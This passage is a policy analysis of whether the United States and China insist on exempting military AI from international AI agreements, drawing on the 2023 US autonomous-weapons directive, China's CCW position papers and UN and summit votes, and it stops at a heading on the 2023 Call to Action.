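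These procedures apply to weapons, so they miss much of what armed forces do with AI. A language model that ranks buildings for a targeting staff, for example, does not select and attack anything itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring far more military AI under the directive. Until the Pentagon adopts such a definition, software that recommends a target to an officer is subject to looser rules than the detailed ones for a missile that chooses its own target.

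NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still discussed the update as pending in late July. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The content of the update is the larger uncertainty. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war, while Horowitz pointed out that officials had expected an update anyway. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the danger to American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

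Congress has added its own rules, which a president cannot revoke by memorandum. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the section also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier requirement about autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel has since approved further measures.

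### From domestic rules to a negotiating position

The United States keeps military AI out of its civilian rules but has separate rules for it. Under Biden, the military and intelligence agencies had a list of banned uses, which M-24-10 did not give the civilian agencies. Directive 3000.09 is older than any of the general AI policies discussed here. The existence of these military rules is one reason the domestic separation does not show that the United States will insist on keeping military AI out of international rules.

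Some proposals would make suppliers of military AI meet stricter requirements than other developers. Vincent describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of judging it material. The bill is meant to protect the Pentagon from its suppliers' failures and would put few limits on the Pentagon itself. But it would use military purchasing to impose safety duties that Congress has not yet imposed on the whole industry.

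In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of Pentagon AI projects, including target recognition. Officials told the auditors that their projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This gives other governments good reason to want more than American assurances, but it doesn't show whether the United States would refuse to give assurances.

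The separation of military from civilian AI also has domestic causes. Civilian regulators may lack security clearances, and a public inventory of AI systems is more useful for hospitals than for spy agencies. Nuclear policy shows that such a separation need not affect diplomacy much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power reactors but not warheads or the navy's reactors, yet the United States signed treaties limiting its nuclear missiles. The commission's jurisdiction gave no indication of whether the country would sign them.

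Better evidence would be an official instruction or statement that the United States will join an AI agreement only if the agreement exempts military AI. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the public text of NSM-25 sets such a condition, and Biden's instructions on international norms in NSM-25 are evidence against one. NSPM-11 doesn't mention international agreements. Its one passage on diplomacy, section 4(e), requires intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, including foreign governance and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state must then develop a strategy for addressing these threats with allies and partners. Both memorandums provided for classified annexes, so the public texts may not include all of either president's instructions.

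Section 4(e) suggests that the present administration sees some other countries' AI rules as possible threats. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. A government with that aim may see little value in mutual limits. A military carve-out wouldn't necessarily change that, since the government could object to foreign rules on civilian AI for the same reason.

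The timing is also hard to reconcile with the inference. American policy separated military AI from civilian AI in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2026, under both presidents. Over the same period, the United States went from leading the work on Resolution 78/265 to voting against the appointment of a UN panel limited to civilian AI. The domestic separation cannot explain this change, because it was in place both before and after.

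Domestic documents can't show whether the United States would give up control over its own military AI rules in return for limits on China, because any government can rewrite its own policies, including governments that go on to sign strict treaties. This problem also applies to a more careful argument for the inference, that Washington may accept limits on military AI only as long as it can write, waive and revoke them by itself. NSM-25 fits that description well, since agencies could waive its precautions and a new president rescinded it less than 20 months after it was signed. An inspection treaty would take away much of that freedom.

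## What China says about regulating military AI

American policy documents on military AI are mostly instructions to American agencies, whereas the Chinese government has used its papers since 2016 to tell other countries what it wants from international rules. China's papers are therefore more relevant to the claim. The government has not asked for a military exemption in any of its main papers, but the rules it proposes would leave most decisions about weapons to each government. That could protect the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, almost as well as an exemption would.

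### The 2021 position paper

China set out its position most fully in a December 2021 paper for a CCW review conference, a meeting the treaty's members hold about every five years to review the treaty. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers military AI in general, under eight headings.

On strategic security, China asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. On military policies, it accepted that countries will keep building advanced weapons and strengthening their "legitimate defense capabilities", but said they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.

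China said under the heading on law and ethics that new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Its most concrete demand, under technological security, was that weapons must be under human control and that countries must make efforts to ensure a human can suspend them at any time. China also wanted limits on the military use of AI data but did not explain which data it meant.

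For research and development, China asked for self-restraint, trained operators and a system of accountability in which humans bear final responsibility. On risk management, it wanted countries to regulate military AI in tiers, avoid using immature technology that could do serious harm, and limit the spread of military AI.

Under the heading of rules-making, China called for joint regulation of military AI and a "universal international regime", with norms based on broad consensus. Under the last heading, international cooperation, it asked developed countries to help developing ones govern AI and opposed "overstretching the notion of national security".

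That last phrase is almost certainly an objection to export controls, which China sees as an abuse of national security arguments. In the rest of the sentence, China calls for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology and defends every country's right to technological progress. This makes it unlikely that the phrase is an attack on national security exceptions like the one in the Council of Europe's convention.

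The phrase "legitimate defense capabilities" matters more for the claim that participation hinges on military carve-outs. It doesn't exempt armed forces from anything, since the demands for human control and legal compliance apply to the same weapons. But China did not define "legitimate", and governments that judge their own weapons will rarely rule against them. China also didn't propose treaty text, an organisation to run the regime or a way to verify compliance. The paper shows that China was willing to discuss rules for its armed forces, but not how strict a rule it would accept.

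### The call for a binding protocol in 2016

China had been more definite five years earlier. The *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

The 1995 laser protocol, which China has joined, prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not prohibit their development or provide for inspections. A similar protocol on military AI would legally bind the PLA without requiring inspections of its bases.

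The reasons China gave in 2016 would have justified a fairly broad protocol. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain. It also worried that no one could be held accountable for their use, and that cheaper weapons would make wars easier to start and more frequent. China argued that national legal reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems because the reviews differ from country to country and their findings are not binding.

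Even then, China saw some military value in the technology, noting that autonomous weapons would suit missions in places with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Until states found a solution, it asked only that they use such weapons with caution, especially around civilians.

### Which weapons China would ban

In 2022, China proposed a much narrower prohibition. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) warns that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. It therefore divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. China again used the laser protocol as its model, but this time it suggested banning only weapons with all five characteristics it listed.

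A loitering munition is a useful test of how much such a ban would cover. It is a small aircraft with an explosive charge that circles an area until it finds a target. An operator enters a search area and a list of enemy radar signals, then launches it. The munition may circle for hours before it detects a listed signal and dives onto the radar without anyone approving the attack. The operator can call it off by radio until it dives. Armies have had weapons of roughly this kind for decades.

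| Characteristic | China's description | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload, and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably, if the task starts after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | No, as long as the radio works |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only listed signals |
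| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

The munition has at most two of the five characteristics, so it would remain legal. If the army removed the radio link because the enemy might jam it, and replaced the list of radar signals with images of people in enemy uniform, the munition would seek out and attack people, and nobody could call it back. It would still have only three of the characteristics, because it attacks a particular kind of target and its software does not change in flight.

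The last two characteristics narrow the ban the most. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target, so a new ban on indiscriminate ones would add little. A weapon that developed unexpected abilities would endanger the army that owned it, so few commanders would want one. China suggested banning only one of the 32 possible combinations of the five characteristics. It also left the list open to additions. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban further.

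China considers weapons acceptable if they are always under human control, a human can suspend them at any time, and they can be used in line with humanitarian law. Each country would choose its own measures for these weapons. This would give governments much the same freedom as a national security exception, but within an agreement about weapons.

The munition without a radio link fits neither category. No one can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable, but it lacks two of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China did not say what should happen to such weapons. A ban on every weapon that fails China's description of an acceptable one would be strict, and it might even cover the original munition where an enemy could jam the radio.

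China wanted the Geneva talks to focus on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. That would exclude software that ranks buildings for a military targeting staff, because the software carries no payload. The American directive on autonomous weapons has a similar gap.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a narrow ban like the laser protocol. China argued that broader talks would add disagreements and make any result harder to reach, and it encouraged states to develop more specific tests for autonomy and evolution. But its position had clearly changed since 2016, when it doubted that autonomous weapons in general could comply with the law. At that time it also dismissed "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. In 2021 and 2022 it made human control its main requirement without defining it.

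### The 2025 papers and the talks of November 2026

China has since become less specific. In a paper for a meeting of the CCW's members, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons and asked for substantive progress as soon as possible. It did not repeat the call for a binding protocol or the five characteristics. This doesn't prove that China had dropped them, because the paper is short, covers the whole convention and gives about as much space to clearing landmines as to autonomous weapons.

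China made a longer statement the same month in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper with a section on military AI. China again asked for human control, compliance with humanitarian law and a "universally inclusive" international mechanism. It promised not to engage in an AI arms race, but also said it was modernising its forces in line with global military trends and its own security needs. Other governments would find it hard to hold China to that promise, since almost any build-up can be described as a response to security needs.

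In the white paper's section on outer space, China called a legally binding instrument the "fundamental solution" to an arms race and pointed to a draft treaty it had written with Russia. For military AI, it asked only for a mechanism and a governance framework based on broad consensus. Since China supported a binding treaty on space in the same paper, the milder wording on AI was probably deliberate.

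China also wrote that rules made by blocs of countries cannot replace universally accepted norms. This may help explain why it declined to endorse the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported these decisions.

None of these papers proposes inspections of military AI. The closest evidence of China's view is its position on nuclear weapons. The white paper says each country should decide voluntarily how transparent to be about them, and that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value in present conditions. If China took the same view of AI, it would publish principles but decline to show its systems to foreign inspectors. This fits the inspection version of the claim, but it is indirect evidence because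 the stated position concerns nuclear weapons.

China most recently indicated its position at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. It was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise blamed the weak outcome on opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China therefore seems closer to its 2016 position than its 2025 papers suggested. But "support or willingness" covers a wide range of views, and China could still insist that the protocol ban only weapons with all five characteristics.

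### China's general proposals on AI

China has also addressed military AI in a proposal about AI in general, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. According to China's State Council Information Office, the initiative and the 2021 position paper ask all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI.

In November 2025, China (2025) submitted the initiative to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which does not handle disarmament. The preamble treats AI governance as a task for all countries and gives equal weight to development and security. China could easily have limited this general text to civilian AI, as the United States did when it led the work on Resolution 78/265. It didn't, which counts against the idea that China regards military AI as unfit for a general agreement.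 However, the initiative's request for prudence requires very little of an army.

China's other large project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China Daily, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). He described its focus as practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

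China's ratification would be valuable evidence if the agreement's scope were clear. China Daily's summary of its aims mentions beneficial, safe and equitable AI but not armed forces, and it is too brief to show whether the agreement excludes military AI or just does not mention it. Hárs (2026) noted in *WAICO emerges*, two days after the signing, that the agreement was not yet public. Neither the United States nor any EU country is a founding member.

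Outside experts mostly see the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to extend Chinese influence. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects the organisation to make China's state-centred approach to AI governance seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly brings together AI projects China already runs with individual countries, though it could also give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. If she is right, joining requires little of any country's armed forces, whatever the agreement says about them.

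### Domestic rules and the PLA

The PLA publishes much less about its AI rules than the Pentagon does. The Interim Measures of 2023, China's main rules for generative AI, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that the PLA used only internally. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Data Security Law of 2021 left military networks and military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. China thus separates military from civilian rules much as the United States does, and in both cases the separation is weak evidence of what the country would demand in a negotiation.

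The rules the PLA follows instead are less clear. China has apparently published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 white paper mentions the need for a quality control system, a way of responding to risks, and training in military ethics, but doesn't specify who checks a weapon or who can stop it from entering service. Other governments therefore can't easily tell whether the PLA already practises the human control that China asks of everyone.

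More is known about what the PLA buys. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of bringing the armed forces and state-owned arms makers closer to civilian firms and researchers. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. An agreement that exempted every organisation with a military contract would exempt all 1,560, including the 1,222 that won just one in those two years.

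### A real offer or cheap terms

Some analysts have read China's papers as attempts to gain standing. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from India's Takshashila Institution, concluded that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible power by starting a discussion in 2021. *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the new era*, from the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, interprets the 2025 paper as a sign of China's ambition to shape the rules for new technologies. A government can want both and still mean what it proposes, so the terms of China's proposals are better evidence of its intentions.

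Several of those terms would disadvantage the United States more than China. A promise not to seek absolute military advantage restricts only a country with a chance of achieving it, and in the 2025 white paper China accused "a certain country", plainly the United States, of pursuing absolute strategic superiority. Removing barriers to technology would mean relaxing American export controls, which would help Chinese developers and probably the PLA. China would choose its own measures for weapons classed as acceptable, and hardly any army wants the weapons it would ban. Requiring consensus, as China insists, would also let it block rules it disliked.

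The main evidence that China's offer is sincere is its 2016 paper. In it, China called for binding law when it could have asked for a declaration, and its arguments about civilians and accountability applied to its own future weapons as much as to other countries'. China has also asked for human control in every major paper since 2021. The offer could be sincere even if it serves China's interests. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is ahead in military AI, they have good reason to want limits on both sides, just as a weaker nuclear power may want a treaty more than a stronger one does.

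On balance, the detailed terms favour the view that China is offering rules that would constrain it little. The 2022 paper is the best evidence for this, because in it China had to say which weapons it would give up, and it named almost none. The general principles are more demanding, but China has not proposed to make them binding or to let anyone check compliance.

China's own papers contradict the claim that it will discuss AI rules only if they leave out the military, but they don't show that it would accept rules that changed what the PLA builds. China could remove much of the doubt by supporting a ban on any autonomous weapon that a human cannot suspend. It has asked countries to work towards this since 2021, and a refusal to make it binding would be strong evidence that China meant the offer to require little of it.

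## Agreements limited to civilian AI, and who accepted them

The United States and China each write separate rules for their own armed forces, but their responses to international agreements show more directly what they will accept. A military carve-out has not always been enough to bring in both countries. The United States has refused to join some AI agreements that had one, while China is not known to have refused any.

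The table lists the main texts since 2023. It includes silent texts, which neither include nor exclude military AI in words.

| Text | Military AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Silent | Signed | Signed |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Excluded | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Excluded | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Excluded | Signed, not ratified | Took no part |
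| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Silent | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI, August 2025 | Excluded | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Excluded | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Silent | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Apparently silent | Did not sign | Did not sign |
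| Russian draft resolution, November 2026 | Excluded | Voted against | Not reported |

### The two resolutions of 2024

Two General Assembly resolutions fit the claim best. The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, adopted in March 2024, and China led the work on resolution 78/311, adopted just over three months later.

The American draft resolution for the UN General Assembly places the limit to civilian AI in its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. Read strictly, the limit applies only where that phrase appears. One of the draft's most demanding paragraphs, which calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, refers only to "artificial intelligence systems". The drafters almost certainly meant the limit to apply there too, but a government very worried about its armed forces would probably have written a tighter exclusion.

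China wrote a tighter military exclusion into its own UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which is about helping developing countries acquire skills, infrastructure and technology. The preamble confines the resolution to the non-military domain and adds that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 did not exclude military AI, so China evidently doesn't insist on this exclusion in everything it proposes.

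Each power backed the other's text only after it had become public. China was not among the 55 sponsors of the American draft on 11 March, or among the governments that promoted it three days later in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. China was one of 123 co-sponsors by the time the General Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March, according to Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024).

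Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* lists 28 initial sponsors of the Chinese draft, including Cuba, Iran and Pakistan but not the United States. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were initial sponsors of both drafts. More than 140 countries eventually co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, including the United States, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus.

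No public record shows who asked for the civilian limit in the American text. The limit was already in the draft of 11 March, so it was not a last-minute concession to win China's sponsorship, though it could have been a concession made during the months of talks before then. When reporters asked about resistance from Russia and China, American officials spoke of "lots of heated conversations" but did not say whether these covered military AI (Khaleej Times, *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution*).

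A simpler explanation is that the Americans had the limit in mind from the start. Officials confirmed that the resolution mirrored Biden's executive order of October 2023, according to Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024). In that order, Biden put the State Department in charge of diplomacy on civilian AI only. Diplomats following those instructions would have written a civilian-only text even if no other country had wanted one. China could then reuse a limit that the whole Assembly had just accepted.

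The UN's division of work also favoured limiting the resolutions to civilian AI. The Assembly took up both drafts under an agenda item on its economic and social conferences, and both are mainly about development. This doesn't fully explain the wording, since a resolution on development could just leave armed forces unmentioned. The Assembly later made the opposite exclusion in its first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which specifies that it "does not cover" AI in the civilian domain. That doesn't suggest that governments insist on exempting civilian AI. The two exclusions look more like a way to keep two sets of talks apart.

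Both ambassadors also supported talks on military AI when they presented their civilian resolutions. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, hoped the negotiations would be a model for discussing peace and security and "responsible military use of AI autonomy", according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Her Chinese counterpart, Fu Cong, told reporters in July that the military side of AI was very important too, and that China broadly supported the idea of an Assembly resolution on it, which some countries were considering, as Lederer reported. Such statements are easy to make, but we would expect the opposite if either government had wanted the civilian limit in order to avoid discussing military AI.

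Neither resolution required much of the two powers. The Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before its adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. Fu complained that the rule did not fit the resolution, but the United States co-sponsored the resolution without withdrawing the rule. If a government can co-sponsor a text that its rival thinks it is already violating, its support is little evidence of how it would treat a text with real obligations. The two resolutions therefore fit the idea that a carve-out is enough to secure both powers' participation, but they also fit the possibility that both would accept almost any text this undemanding.

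### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which excludes defence and has an exception for national security, would be better evidence because it creates legal obligations. The United States signed it in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature.

The defence exclusion comes from the Council's Statute, so the treaty would have included it even if the United States had never joined the talks. If American negotiators had wanted the treaty to cover armies, they would have had to propose that in another organisation.

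The national security exception is harder to explain, because the drafters chose to include it. American officials probably welcomed it, but European governments also had reasons to want it. The European Union's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI treaty without the exception would have gone further than the EU's own law.

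American negotiators were better known for wanting governments to be able to leave private companies out of the treaty, a demand Euractiv reported during the talks. Article 3(1) partly meets that demand. Parties must apply the treaty to public authorities, but for companies they may choose other measures that serve the same purpose. If the United States signed because of a concession, the one on companies is at least as plausible a reason as the one on national security.

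The AI convention's two carve-outs were enough for the Biden administration to sign it, but the United States has not yet ratified it. This isn't a formal refusal. The United States was also slow to ratify the Council's cybercrime convention, which it signed in 2001 and ratified in 2006, and other signatories of the AI convention have been slow as well. Military coverage can't be what is holding the United States back, because the treaty already excludes both defence and national security.

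China's absence from the treaty doesn't show whether its participation hinges on a military carve-out, because China is not a member of the Council and took no part in the negotiations. Countries in that position can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the Council invites them with the unanimous consent of the parties.

### Summit declarations that do not mention military AI

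An express carve-out makes clear that an agreement does not cover military AI, which is left open when the text doesn't mention military use. If the United States and China needed that clarity, they should have been more reluctant to sign texts that don't mention military use than texts with a carve-out. The summit declarations do not show this pattern.

The United States and China both signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration concerns "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and warns that they could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. It neither mentions nor exempts armed forces, although they could use the same models. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reported that an American official traced both the Bletchley framework and resolution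 78/265 to voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023. The Biden administration thus put similar ideas into both texts, and China accepted both, although only the resolution has a military carve-out.

China has been less consistent about the later summits in this series. It attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the resulting statement, which the United States signed. In Paris the following February, China signed the summit statement and the United States did not.

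The Paris declaration of 2025 required nothing of armed forces, so military coverage is a poor explanation for the American refusal to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The United Kingdom also declined, partly because it thought the declaration did too little to address the harder questions about national security. Its objection runs against the view of carve-out advocates, who tend to assume that leaving security out of an agreement can only help it.

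A year later, the Trump administration and China both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. The declaration was voluntary and dealt with subjects such as access to AI and economic growth. The American delegation accepted it despite rejecting global governance of AI at the same summit. A change of president therefore doesn't fully explain why the United States refused the declaration in Paris. The New Delhi text may just have been easier to accept.

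Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web, in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", reported that six countries and ten companies did, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. None of the reported terms specifically concerns military AI. But almost every other government was absent too, so we can't learn anything about military carve-outs from this case without knowing whether France sought American and Chinese signatures and what those governments replied.

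The declarations' silence about armed forces shows that the United States and China can join a text that doesn't expressly exempt their militaries, but not that either would accept military rules. They may have accepted this silence because the declarations were not binding, in which case the lack of obligations explains the participation that people attribute to the carve-out.

### The UN panel and dialogue

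The UN's scientific panel on AI is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a carve-out is enough to secure US and Chinese participation. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Both have little power. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

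Joining a consensus is weak evidence of support, but the American choice that day was more deliberate than most. At the same meeting, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote on a routine text about the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The vote was 114 to 1, with only the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. She could have asked for a vote on the AI panel too but did not, so the delegation must have found the panel tolerable at the time, or at least not worth opposing.

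In February 2026, the United States forced a vote on appointing the experts to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. The American delegate's stated reason was that the UN was exceeding its mandate. One of the experts was a retired University of Colorado professor and two were Chinese, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Countries can vote for reasons unrelated to what a panel covers. Ukraine, for example, abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

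The February vote still weakens the claim that a carve-out is sufficient, even though the United States had already accepted the agreement in August and the vote was only about putting it into effect. A panel can't start work without members, and negotiators gain little from exempting military AI if doing so secures American participation only until the agreement begins to operate.

In February the United States publicly objected to the UN's role, and unless other evidence appears, that is the more likely reason for its opposition. It may also have distrusted the carve-out. The panel studies general-purpose models, and an honest report on what such a model can do will often reveal something about its military uses. A finding that models can locate weaknesses in computer networks, for example, is relevant to both hospitals and cyber commands, so the United States might see even a civilian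 panel as a security problem. However, the panel's subject was the same in August, when the United States let the resolution pass.

In February 2026, the United States voted against a UN panel that expressly excluded military AI, but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had no such exclusion. The panel was a standing body inside the UN, while the declaration created no new institution with authority over governments. This institutional difference predicts the American choices better than the military carve-out does.

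### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee voted on a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI in development. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that the draft expressly excludes military applications.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Kommersant and the legal news agency RAPSI give 42. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union's members, Canada and Japan voted against the draft.

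American diplomats objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. They probably meant open-source AI, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that some countries had complained during the talks that it was getting too much attention. Other critics accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the summary by the dialogue's co-chairs. According to RAPSI, Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages. The draft still emphasised technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the needs of developing countries.

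The other opponents mostly complained about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. EconoTimes reports no objections about military AI.

This draft had much in common with resolution 78/265, which the United States had led two and a half years earlier. Both exclude military AI and deal with AI in development. Kommersant quotes the Russian draft as requiring respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, in words that closely follow paragraph 5 of the American text. The two texts had different sponsors and made different requests beyond these, and the United States had a different president when each was proposed. The United States led the first and opposed the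 second even though both had the same carve-out, so the carve-out can't have decided its position.

But many Western governments had reason to distrust a Russian draft co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, whatever it covered. The 57 votes against it included countries that supported the UN panel, such as the members of the EU, which had welcomed the consensus of August 2025. So the vote doesn't show that the United States would refuse every civilian-only text at the UN, though it does refute the claim that a carve-out is sufficient, because that claim makes no exception for an unwelcome sponsor.

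The United States also voted against several other development texts at the same meeting. It was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on trade, because it thought the subject belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It also voted against a text on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 votes to 3, saying it could not support the text because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. These objections were about the UN's role and Iran, so leaving military uses out of an AI resolution does not guarantee US support.

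A military carve-out is therefore not sufficient to secure US participation. It may make participation more likely, but there is little evidence that it does. The Biden administration accepted texts with and without express carve-outs, and the Trump administration has accepted some texts of each kind and refused others. There are too few cases to measure a small effect, and the texts differ in many other ways. A carve-out might still matter in an agreement with stricter obligations, because the armed forces would have more to avoid.

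China's record fits the sufficiency version better. China co-sponsored the American resolution, wrote its own, joined the consensus on the panel and voted for the panel's members. But these texts also gave China other things it wants, including a central role for the UN and help for developing countries. According to the United Nations, the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, pressed for capacity-building and a fuller say in AI governance when the Assembly created the panel. China might well have accepted the same texts without the military exclusion.

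The November vote could fit this pattern or be an exception to it. China was not among the co-sponsors that Kommersant named, and neither the Russian reports nor EconoTimes includes its vote. It probably voted in favour, since the draft's concern about a few countries and companies controlling AI matches China's complaints. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026, and a recorded vote there would show whether China supports it.

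## Declarations on responsible military AI, and who endorsed them

Nearly all the civilian texts either have a military carve-out or don't mention armed forces, so they can't show whether the United States and China need one. A better test is how the two governments respond to declarations that are entirely about military AI. There have been four main ones since 2023, three from the REAIM summits and one written by the United States. All are voluntary, and none has a general military carve-out.

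| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not mentioned |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Included |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not mentioned |

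### The 2023 Call to Action

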